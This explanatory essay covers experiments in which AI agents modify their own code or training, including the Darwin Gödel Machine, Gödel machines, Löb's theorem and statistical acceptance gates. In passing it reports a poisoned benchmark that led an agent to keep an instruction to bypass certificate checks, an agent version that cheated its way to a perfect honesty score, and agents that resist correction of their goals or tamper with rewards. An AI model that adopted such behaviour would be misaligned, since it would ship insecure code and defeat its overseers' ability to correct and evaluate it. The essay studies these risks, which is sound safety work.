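# Experiments in which AI systems modify themselves, and the safety arguments for and against them

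## What an AI system changes when it modifies itself

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, improvement procedure, weights, training process or model design. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example. The experiment began with a coding agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools for writing software. The agent's file-editing tool could only display or overwrite whole files. The agent rewrote the tool so that it could also show a chosen range of lines, and the researchers' program tested the new version of the agent on a set of programming tasks. A version with the improved viewer then replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another.

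An agent's underlying model is the trained language model it calls. This model stayed frozen throughout the experiment, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training sets, did not change. The agent code around the model consists of the prompts, tools, memory and workflow. Other texts call it the scaffold or harness. Experiments of this kind usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a running program can read, change or reach. They score each version on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the score to decide whether the changed version is better.

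### The parts a system could change

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, rank changes by how deep they go. A deeper change can influence more of the system's later decisions, and it tends to be harder to trace or undo. Their survey uses three levels. A finer division gives six parts, starting with the shallowest:

1. Prompts and tools, along with everything else in the agent code. The coding agent described above also gained a check that rejects a solution if it is empty or touches only the test files, and a loop that then tries again, up to three attempts in all.
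2. The improvement procedure, which is the part of a system that decides what to change and writes the change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine some of this stayed fixed: a hand-written step turned past test results into an instruction for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the whole procedure editable (they call it the meta agent), and their system went on to add a persistent memory and a way of tracking its own performance.
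3. The weights of the underlying model. A system can change these by, for instance, generating training data and then training on it. *SIA* (2026) treats weight updates and edits to the agent code as two separate levers and uses both.
4. The training code: the scripts that select data, define the objective and adjust the weights. An edit here affects every model that the code goes on to train. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work, because training a language model takes so much computation.
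5. The design of the neural network, meaning such things as how many layers it has and how they connect. Today's large language models rest on one basic design, the transformer, and a substantially new design generally means training a new model.
6. The outer loop, the part of the experiment that selects which versions continue and scores them. Researchers normally close it to the system's own edits. Zhang and colleagues kept it closed in the main *Hyperagents* experiments, and report only preliminary results on letting the system revise the rule that picks which version to build on.

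The outer loop is ordinary code, which is far easier to edit than a neural network. It comes last because an edit there changes what counts as an improvement, and every later change has to meet the new standard. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a survey that uses a similar order, from a system's outputs to its evaluation criteria.

How deep a modification goes depends more on what the modified part does than on what it is made of. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, illustrate this with two prompts. One tells a coding agent to run tests before it submits a patch. The other controls which of the agent's past attempts go into its training data. Both may be a few lines of English, but the second shapes what the model learns from then on.

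### What "architecture" refers to

The word "architecture" can be confusing here. In machine learning it usually means the design of the neural network, but Zhou and colleagues use it for the harness, the workflow and the division of labour among several agents, and treat the model's parameters as separate. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "architecture search" means that an agent changes the graph of its own components. *Darwin Gödel Machine* begins by criticizing most AI systems for having fixed, human-designed architectures, but its experiment leaves the neural network unchanged. In most published experiments on agents that redesign themselves, the agents change the program around a frozen model.

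Whether a system edits its agent code or its model's weights matters for risk, mainly because agent code is text, so a reviewer can read an edit line by line and restore the old version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. A weight update alters a very large number of values, and nobody can tell how the model's behavior will change just by reading them. A frozen model also limits what the system can do, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge of their own agents, because better tools only let it use more of the ability the model already has. A clean safety record with agent code therefore does not automatically extend to systems that retrain themselves.

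Changes to an agent's code can still do damage, and that code often contains the safeguards. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission rules, along with prompt templates and tool descriptions, among the things an improvement agent may revise. Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave the Hyperagents system a poisoned benchmark containing tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The improvement procedure added a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The harmful change was a plain-language instruction, which is one of the shallowest changes a system can make to itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates an agent's edits to its own system prompt as high risk, one step below updates to the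 weights, which seems about right.

### Self-modification, recursion and AI-assisted development

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved system helps to produce the next improvement. A system can modify itself without starting any such process, and Pu and colleagues make the difference precise. They write $h$ for whatever performs the tasks (a model, possibly with its prompts, memory and tools), $B$ for the choices that govern how $h$ learns, such as the training objective and the rules for selecting data, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the procedure that revises $B$. If $t$ counts completed cycles, $E$ is new experience and $F$ is feedback, then

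$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$\mathcal{U}_t : (B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1}) \mapsto (B_{t+1}, \mathcal{U}_{t+1})$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{B_t}$ is the learning process under the current choices, and the arrow runs from what the procedure takes in to what it produces. Conventional machine learning is the top line with $B$ held constant. The recursion comes from $\mathcal{U}$ standing at both ends of the bottom line: the procedure produces its own replacement, and the replacement runs the next cycle.

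The paper's worked example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first, which changes $h$. It might instead rewrite the rule that picks its training examples, so that more of them correct a missed test, which changes $B$. Or it might change how it produces such rules, for example by replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Only this last change makes the process recursive by the paper's definition, and only if the agent keeps it and uses it in later cycles.

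The agent that improved its own editing tool meets the looser definition, since the new tool was available for the next edit. It arguably misses the strict one, because a fixed step still produced the instructions for what to work on. Zhang and colleagues point out that limitation in *Hyperagents* but still call the Darwin Gödel Machine a practical instance of recursive self-improvement in coding. Claims that a system "recursively self-improves" are hard to compare unless the reader knows which definition each claimant is using.

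Using AI to help write a company's next model is different from an AI system modifying itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged. The same account identifies the choice of research directions as the remaining bottleneck. Claude was not rewriting itself in this work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement could happen through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, without any program editing itself. A rising AI share of the work does not establish that this is happening, because the improvements from one round must also increase the capacity to make the next.

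### Origins

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), decades before anyone could test it. He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design machines better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He declined to guess what principles those later machines would be based on. His argument is about machines designing their successors and does not require a program to edit its own code.

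EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, edited itself in a limited way. It stored its rules of thumb for solving problems as pieces of code that it could alter and test. Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, so a person still judged what counted as better.

Self-rewriting is the core of "seed AI", a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he invented. In *Re: AI*, a message in an online discussion, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and "its own architecture". It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of the available hardware or could create nanotechnology. He wrote at the time that he was not worried about such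 a system becoming humanity's nemesis.

### The experimental cycle

Current experiments are far more modest than a seed AI, and most of them follow a cycle that Pu and colleagues divide into four steps. The system diagnoses a weakness from records of its past attempts and their results. It then proposes a change. An evaluation checks whether the change fixes the weakness and whether it makes the system worse at anything else. Finally, the change is either discarded or adopted as the starting point for later cycles. *Code as Agent Harness* describes much the same loop, with a separate first stage for collecting data on earlier runs.

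Experiments differ in who or what carries out each step. With the editing tool, the agent read its own test logs, proposed a feature and wrote it, while a fixed outer loop scored each version and selected which to keep. The loop kept any version that still ran and could still edit code, even if its score was no higher, because a mediocre version may lead to a strong one several edits later. The kept versions form the experiment's archive, and the chain of edits from the first version to a given one is that version's lineage.

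The timing of a change is also a design choice. Zhou and colleagues observe that a system that adopts a change early can act on fresh feedback but may be relying on incomplete evidence. Waiting allows broader testing but delays the improvement.

Most of the difficulty is in the evaluation step, since "better" means only what the evaluator measures. Evaluation can fail through objective hacking, where a system raises its score without solving the problem the score is meant to measure. It can also miss safety drift, an unintended loss of safe behaviour over successive self-modifications, which a benchmark of programming tasks may not detect.

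Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of self-modification loop by how much people are involved: loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, and closed loops with no human review. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly all of which study systems that improve against a fixed external standard while people audit the outcomes. Closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators are rare in these papers, but Chen and colleagues consider the safety stakes highest there. They caution that their sample covers work inside the leading AI companies only to the extent that the companies publish it.

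Researchers disagree about what should be required before a system adopts a change and builds on it. Some would require a mathematical proof that the change is beneficial, as Jürgen Schmidhuber did in his theoretical design for the Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper argues that most useful changes can't be proven beneficial in practice, and accepts results from tests run in a sandbox instead. Others would let the work proceed only as fast as people can review it, for example by requiring a delay between training a new model and letting it work on its successors. Still others would allow no such changes until developers have shown that they can control the resulting systems.

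## The case for allowing only changes that are proved beneficial

Proof from stated axioms is the strictest of these standards. The main reason to require it is that errors accumulate. If each adopted change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, then over 1,000 changes the chance of at least one harmful change is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The risk could be higher in practice, because a bad change to the improvement procedure can cause it to misjudge every later change. A change backed by a valid proof from true axioms does not add to this risk.

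Schmidhuber (2003) also argues in *Gödel Machines* that fully testing a strategy could take the rest of a machine's life, because the strategy's value may depend on everything that happens in that time. A proof can sometimes establish that value in advance, and a finished proof is quick to check. Schmidhuber's aim was performance rather than safety. He wanted a machine that could take over the human work of inventing better learning algorithms and proving that they help.

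### How a Gödel machine decides

The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any part of itself. Its starting program has two parts that share the computer's time. One part, which can use any existing learning method, acts in the environment and collects rewards. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the whole program, including itself.

The designer first supplies the axioms. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory, and others give the full starting program. The environment axioms describe whatever the designer knows about the machine's surroundings, which may be only a set of probability distributions that could govern them. The designer also includes the standard rules of arithmetic and probability.

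The designer also supplies a utility function, which defines what counts as better. A typical one is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value if the distribution $\mu$ governs the environment.

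The proof searcher then runs many small programs, giving the shorter ones more time, and each program builds a proof line by line. A new line has to be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of something the machine has read from its own memory, so no invalid proof can arise. These small programs also write candidate replacements for the machine's current software. Schmidhuber calls the current candidate *switchprog*. The machine adopts it only when a proof ends in the target theorem:

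$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\ Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\ Env(t_1)]$$

The switch bit is a bit of memory that determines whether the machine hands over control, and $\oplus$ means "the same state, except with the bit set as shown". In words, handing control to *switchprog* at time $t_1$ gives higher expected utility than keeping the present program, which would go on searching for other candidates. $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If the machine can't finish the check before then, it abandons the switch. Otherwise *switchprog* takes over, and it may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

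"Keep the present program", on the right-hand side, covers every candidate that the searcher might find later, so a proof of the theorem shows that adopting this candidate now is better than waiting for any of them. This result is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. He also argues that one proof covers all later rewrites, because the utility function runs to the end of the machine's life and so includes the effects of any changes the new program makes to itself.

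"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a change is compared only with what this particular searcher would have found. A machine with a poor searcher can therefore correctly adopt a mediocre change. The machine may also never find a change to adopt. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove with its axioms in the time it has.

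The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which isn't enough for safety. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, for example about how long a battery lasts, and a switch that is proved beneficial from them can then be harmful.

### What the proof has to cover

Suppose a machine has 1,000 tasks left, each of which takes ten seconds, and its utility is higher the sooner it finishes. It finds a rewrite of its program that takes 500 seconds to install and halves the time per task. Finishing with the old program would take $1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000$ seconds. Switching would take $500 + 1{,}000 \times 5 = 5{,}500$ seconds, a saving of 4,500.

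The machine has to prove much more than that the new code is faster. The rewrite takes 500 seconds and saves five seconds per task, so it saves time overall only if more than 100 tasks remain. The machine must also keep running long enough to benefit. If it were going to shut down after 800 seconds, it would finish 80 tasks with the old program but only 60 with the new one. The new program's answers must earn as much reward as the old program's, and installing it must not break anything else.

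Then there is the comparison with waiting. Suppose that another 1,000 seconds of searching, with the tasks on hold, might turn up a second rewrite that also takes 500 seconds to install but cuts each task to two seconds. If the search succeeds, the machine finishes after $1{,}000 + 500 + 2{,}000 = 3{,}500$ seconds. If it fails, the machine installs the first rewrite after all and finishes after 6,500. With $q$ as the chance of success, the expected total is

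$$3{,}500q + 6{,}500(1-q) = 6{,}500 - 3{,}000q$$

which is less than 5,500 whenever $q$ exceeds one third. So before the machine can adopt a rewrite that is plainly faster, it has to prove that its own chance of finding the better one is below one in three.

Some changes are easier to prove beneficial than others. Schmidhuber notes that the proof only has to show which option is better, not calculate the utility of either. His example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install.

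### What self-modification does to goals

A machine that can rewrite all of its own code can rewrite its utility function. Schmidhuber would allow this only after the machine proves that the new function is better according to the old one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent has reason to keep its goals. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy (the rule for selecting actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. They compare three ways of valuing the future.

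| Agent | Judges future outcomes by | Expects its future actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy (the result is the same) | seeks it | cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

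The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent submits the command because it guarantees the highest possible total utility. That total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, since utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. An ignorant agent may or may not submit the command, because it doesn't account for the effect on its later moves. A realistic agent refuses because it expects that its future self would stop trying to win, and it judges that future by its current goal.

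Everitt and colleagues prove the general result for realistic agents. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function. They prove this one replacement at a time. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, installing a policy that would act worse after even one possible observation has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent never does it.

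The Gödel machine values the future in the realistic way, so its goals should survive its rewrites. This can help safety, but it also preserves any mistakes in the goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant it to learn its values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. Their theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. A Gödel machine whose utility is expected reward has the same weakness. If it could prove that interfering with the source of its rewards would raise the total, the change would satisfy the target theorem.

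### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In the example with 1,000 tasks, the new program only had to work through a list. In recursive self-improvement, it would also use its own proofs to approve further rewrites. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined that situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes their set-up as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one will achieve a goal $g$. The *Tiling Agents* entry on the online forum LessWrong explains that trust here means the first agent can prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

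Say the successor uses the same axioms and the same rule as its parent, which is to take an action $b$ only after proving that $b$ leads to $g$. The parent knows this. To approve the successor it needs one more step, from "the system proves that $b$ leads to $g$" to "$b$ leads to $g$". This looks like a formality, but Löb's theorem blocks it. Write $\Box X$ for "the system proves $X$" and $\vdash$ for what the system actually proves. The theorem then states:

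$$\text{if } \vdash \Box X \to X, \text{ then } \vdash X$$

A proof system can prove "if $X$ is provable in this system, then $X$ is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof uses a self-referring sentence $L$, which is equivalent to "if the system proves $L$, then $X$". Assume that the system proves $\Box X \to X$. It can then reason as follows. If $L$ has a proof, then so does "if the system proves $L$, then $X$". The system can also prove that $L$ is provable, because it can check its own proofs. Together these give a proof of $X$, so $X$ is true by the assumption. The system has therefore proved that if it proves $L$, then $X$. This is equivalent to $L$, so the system has proved $L$, and $X$ follows.

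The parent must therefore prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions leads to the goal, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think of things its parent couldn't. This problem arises even if the successor is no different from its parent and gives no cause for suspicion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such an agent can't even affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the modification. A stronger set of axioms can be used to prove a weaker set sound, so the parent could build a successor with slightly weaker axioms, which could do the same in turn. An agent that starts with axioms ten levels above the weakest can approve ten generations this way, but each generation can prove less than the one before.

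Schmidhuber is right that one proof of the target theorem would cover all later rewrites, but Löb's theorem restricts when a machine could prove it.

There are possible ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests limiting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* looks at estimates that are based on arguments weaker than proof and can be overturned by later arguments. A system that relied on such estimates could plausibly trust itself, but it would lack the certainty that made proof attractive.

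### Axioms for a language model

Even without Löb's theorem, a proof is only as good as its axioms and utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that any proof about the environment rests on assumed probabilities, and concludes that "logical certainty is an illusion". The objection is fair, but a proof at least requires the designer to write the assumptions down. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that proof-based frameworks leave open whether a modified system will still generalize (do well on cases it hasn't learned from).

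Proving that a change is beneficial is much harder for language-model agents. For example, the coding agent that gave itself a tool for viewing a chosen range of lines would have to prove that a particular language model solves more programming tasks with the tool than without it. Axioms could in principle describe the model's arithmetic, including every weight. But nobody has a theory for predicting from billions of weights how often the model will misread a file, and nobody has axioms for the programming tasks that future users will bring. A proof that simply followed the arithmetic would amount to testing the model on every task. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

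Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by improvements that the machine can't prove useful. He wrote that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, then humans can't do much either. That seems hasty, because engineers often adopt useful changes on evidence far weaker than proof.

Requiring proof unavoidably means rejecting some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate, meaning a program that always reaches a decision to accept or reject a proposed change, can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then succeeds if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate accepts it. A gate that requires proof never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how many of the missed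 improvements anyone would want. The lack of usable axioms is the more serious problem for today's agents.

### What an unattainable standard is good for

Defenders of proof can accept all this and still reply that the standard helps identify what a test leaves open. A benchmark run shows that a new version did better on certain tasks within a certain time. The target theorem also covers the rest of the machine's life, the later changes that the new version will approve, and whether waiting would have been better.

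An agent's benchmark score can rise while its abilities decline, as an example from Moser and colleagues shows. An agent can solve all ten tasks on a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and leaves the agent unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five. Every update passes the test without any cheating, but no sound proof could have shown that any of them increased the number of tasks the agent can solve. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, a modest fix that requires knowing that the score and the agent's abilities can differ in this way.

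### Attempts to revive the approach

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and rewrites itself. They argue that a suitable version is equivalent to a Gödel machine and so has the same optimality guarantee. The program needs a complete description of itself, and they find no evidence that current language models have such a description of themselves.

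Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe a more practical system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and present it as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. They found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so their system estimates that potential instead. This partly restores the target theorem's focus on the future, but the system does not require a proof that each change is beneficial.

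Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate. The designer picks a limit $\delta$ on the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The system freezes each candidate before testing it, compares it with the current version on fresh samples, and adopts it only if the evidence meets a threshold that gets stricter with every attempt. One suitable schedule allows attempt number $k$ an error probability of

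$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These allowances add up to no more than $\delta$ however long the process runs. With $\delta$ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%. Failed attempts use up their allowance too, so the system can't keep retesting a candidate until it passes by chance.

The certificate addresses the accumulation of errors directly, but it requires a lot of testing. Suppose a change raises the success rate by five percentage points, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. About 8,100 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt, and about 13,100 on the tenth, according to the paper's formula for one simple test. A better test might need fewer, but for a coding agent, each comparison means running both versions on a programming task.

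In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had the system choose settings for a standard method of numerical integration, in 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes each. When changes only had to pass a quick screen of eight comparisons, the system adopted at least one that was no improvement in 76.5% of the sequences at one accuracy setting. That figure includes changes with no effect, so it overstates the harm. The paper also describes a run with an image classifier, in which the procedure accepted one new version and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure works from end to end, but two decisions are too few to establish its error rate.

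The guarantee is also much narrower than Schmidhuber's. It covers one declared score on a fixed distribution of tasks, and it doesn't compare adopting a change with continuing to search. The evaluator, the test data and the record of spent allowances all have to stay out of the system's reach, so a system that rewrote its outer loop would lose the guarantee. In a later revision, Wu and colleagues describe two successors from 2026, SEA and Safe Harness. SEA builds similar statistical gates into a larger agent, but has no proof that the combination is safe when the agent's changes alter the distribution of tasks it faces.

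## The case for testing changes in a sandbox: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A test requires much less than a proof. The changed version has to run, and its results on a set of tasks help determine whether it becomes a basis for further changes. Researchers who work this way expect many changes to fail, and they use the sandbox to limit the damage when they do. They still have to explain why self-modifying systems are worth building, and several have tried to.

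### Why researchers run these experiments

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune describes a pattern in the history of machine learning in which researchers design something by hand, then let a program learn part of it, and eventually let it learn the whole. In computer vision, programmers first wrote the systems themselves. Later they wrote only the detectors for edges and textures, and a learning algorithm worked out how to combine them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the whole task from images and did it better. Clune expects the design of AI systems to follow the same pattern. He proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn a network's design, its learning method and the environments it trains in. He cites evolution as evidence that this can work, since a simple process produced the human mind, although it needed an enormous amount of computation.

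Clune's ultimate aim is AI at least as capable as people, but he argues that the research would be useful long before then. A program that searches for better designs can help with ordinary tasks, even if the final goal proves impossible. Zhang and colleagues, with Clune as one of two senior authors, argue in their Darwin Gödel Machine paper that automated AI research, if done safely, would bring the benefits of AI much sooner. That is a good reason to want automated research, but the argument depends on the research being safe and gives no reason to think it is.

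Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) make a different argument, based on safety, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They discuss open-ended search, which keeps producing new designs instead of working towards a single target, and want researchers to study how far people can control such systems before one becomes powerful enough for the answer to be critical. In one experiment they propose, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies end up with similar designs, researchers can roughly predict what the search will produce. If the designs diverge, a harmless result from one run is only weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

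Ecoffet and colleagues cite biological interventions that succeeded and others that failed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. The paper makes few confident recommendations, which seems right given how little anyone had tested.

Learning from weak systems works only if they resemble the stronger ones that come later. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance suited to an early stage of an open-ended system may stop working as the system changes. Clune thought that a project might achieve very little until a few key ingredients came together and then improve abruptly, so the first person to succeed might find out only afterwards. He considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first.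 If progress is gradual, small experiments can provide warnings, but before an abrupt jump they could be falsely reassuring.

Public experiments also leave a record that outsiders can study. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and their archive records which earlier version each new one came from, so a reviewer can find the edit that introduced a problem.

Self-improvement might even serve safety directly, since it tends to increase whatever its score measures and researchers could include safety in the score. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a model that falsely claimed to have used its tools, but one version earned a perfect score by cheating. They also suggest including a part that the system can't modify and that can halt the rest. These ideas depend on a good measure of safety, and researchers are far better at measuring whether a program passes its tests.

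Clune wrote that the largest ethical concern with AI-generating algorithms is that they are by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that creates intelligence superior to our own. He also warned that some ways of rewarding progress could produce dangerous agents. Imitating the harsher side of evolution, for example, might favor agents that are deceptive or violent. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a much narrower experiment that rewards agents only for writing code that works.

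### The starting agent

The experiment began with a single coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model Anthropic released in October 2024. The agent had one tool for running commands in a Bash shell, the standard text interface to a Linux computer, and another for viewing, creating and overwriting files. A single prompt gave the agent the location of the code, the problem to solve and instructions for running the project's tests.

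Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. A simple agent also leaves many easy improvements to find, so starting from a polished commercial agent would probably have produced smaller gains.

The experimenters chose coding because an agent that modifies itself is editing a program. A test of programming ability should therefore also show, at least roughly, how good the agent is at modifying itself. The paper calls this a key assumption. Ecoffet and colleagues would describe it as a possible gap between what the experimenters want, an agent that is good at improving itself, and what the search rewards, an agent that is good at fixing bugs in other people's software. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments found that these overlap only in part.

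### Choosing which version to build on

Each cycle starts by choosing a parent, the version that will modify itself next. For every version $i$ in the archive, the program computes

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the version's benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first formula turns the score into a weight that rises most steeply around $\alpha_0$, and $\lambda$ controls how steep the rise is. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha_0$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 10. The second formula reduces the weight of versions that already have working children. The chance of selection, $p_i$, is the version's share of the total weight.

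Suppose the archive holds three versions:

| Version | Score | Working children | $s$ | $h$ | $s \times h$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 15.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 40.7% |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 43.8% |

B has the highest score, but C is slightly more likely to be the next parent because B already has three working children. If none of them had children, B's chance would be about 61%, C's 33% and A's 6%. A's chance never reaches zero, so the program can always return to a weak version that turns out to contain a useful idea. It excludes only versions with a perfect score.

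### From a failed task to an edit

The paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own test logs, but according to the appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did most of that analysis. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because they found that it reasoned better than the alternatives. They gave it the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. They instructed it to propose one improvement that would help on any project, and to write it up as a feature request like those programmers file on the code-sharing site GitHub.

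The parent then made the requested change to its own code. In several cases it also wrote tests for the new feature. For example, when it added the check that rejects empty solutions, it wrote a test using a solution that contained only blank space.

Giving o1 the private tests was risky because it could have passed on the answers, for example by requesting a tool that recognizes particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they read the logs and edits and found no sign that o1 had done this. The edits that led to the best version are general, which supports their conclusion.

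### Testing in stages

The program tested new versions on one of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has 225 shorter exercises in six languages, and the agent usually writes the solution in a single file.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing one version on all 500 tasks would cost about $2,900, and the experiment produced 80 versions. So the program tested them in stages. Each version first attempted 10 tasks, which showed whether it could still edit code. A version that could then attempted another 50. If it solved more than 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted 140 more, for a total of 200.

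Scores from samples of this size are noisy. If a version can solve 40% of such tasks on average, its score on 60 of them will typically be off by about six percentage points, and its score on 200 by about three and a half. The 200 tasks were also not very varied, since 153 came from the web framework Django and the rest from two other projects.

Only about half of the 80 versions could still edit code and so entered the archive. Their scores affected only how likely the program was to build on them, a far looser rule than Schmidhuber's.

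Unlike proof, testing also requires researchers to run the changed version before they know whether it is safe. Ecoffet and colleagues list this as an open problem and call for ways to find good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. Without such a method, researchers need a sandbox that can contain whatever they run in it.

### What the experiment achieved

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues looked up the results of OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source agent using the same underlying model, and found that it had solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine had roughly matched skilled human designers, although the best commercial agents still scored higher.

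On Polyglot, the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, to attempt the tasks and Claude to modify themselves. Scores on a sample of 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The gain shrank because the program had picked its best version by its score on the sample, which favours versions that did well there by luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from a sample that the program used to pick the winner, so it may be somewhat too high.

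The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly in model usage fees. The Decoder expected the cost to limit practical use until models became far more efficient (*Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*). A Polyglot run was much cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks.

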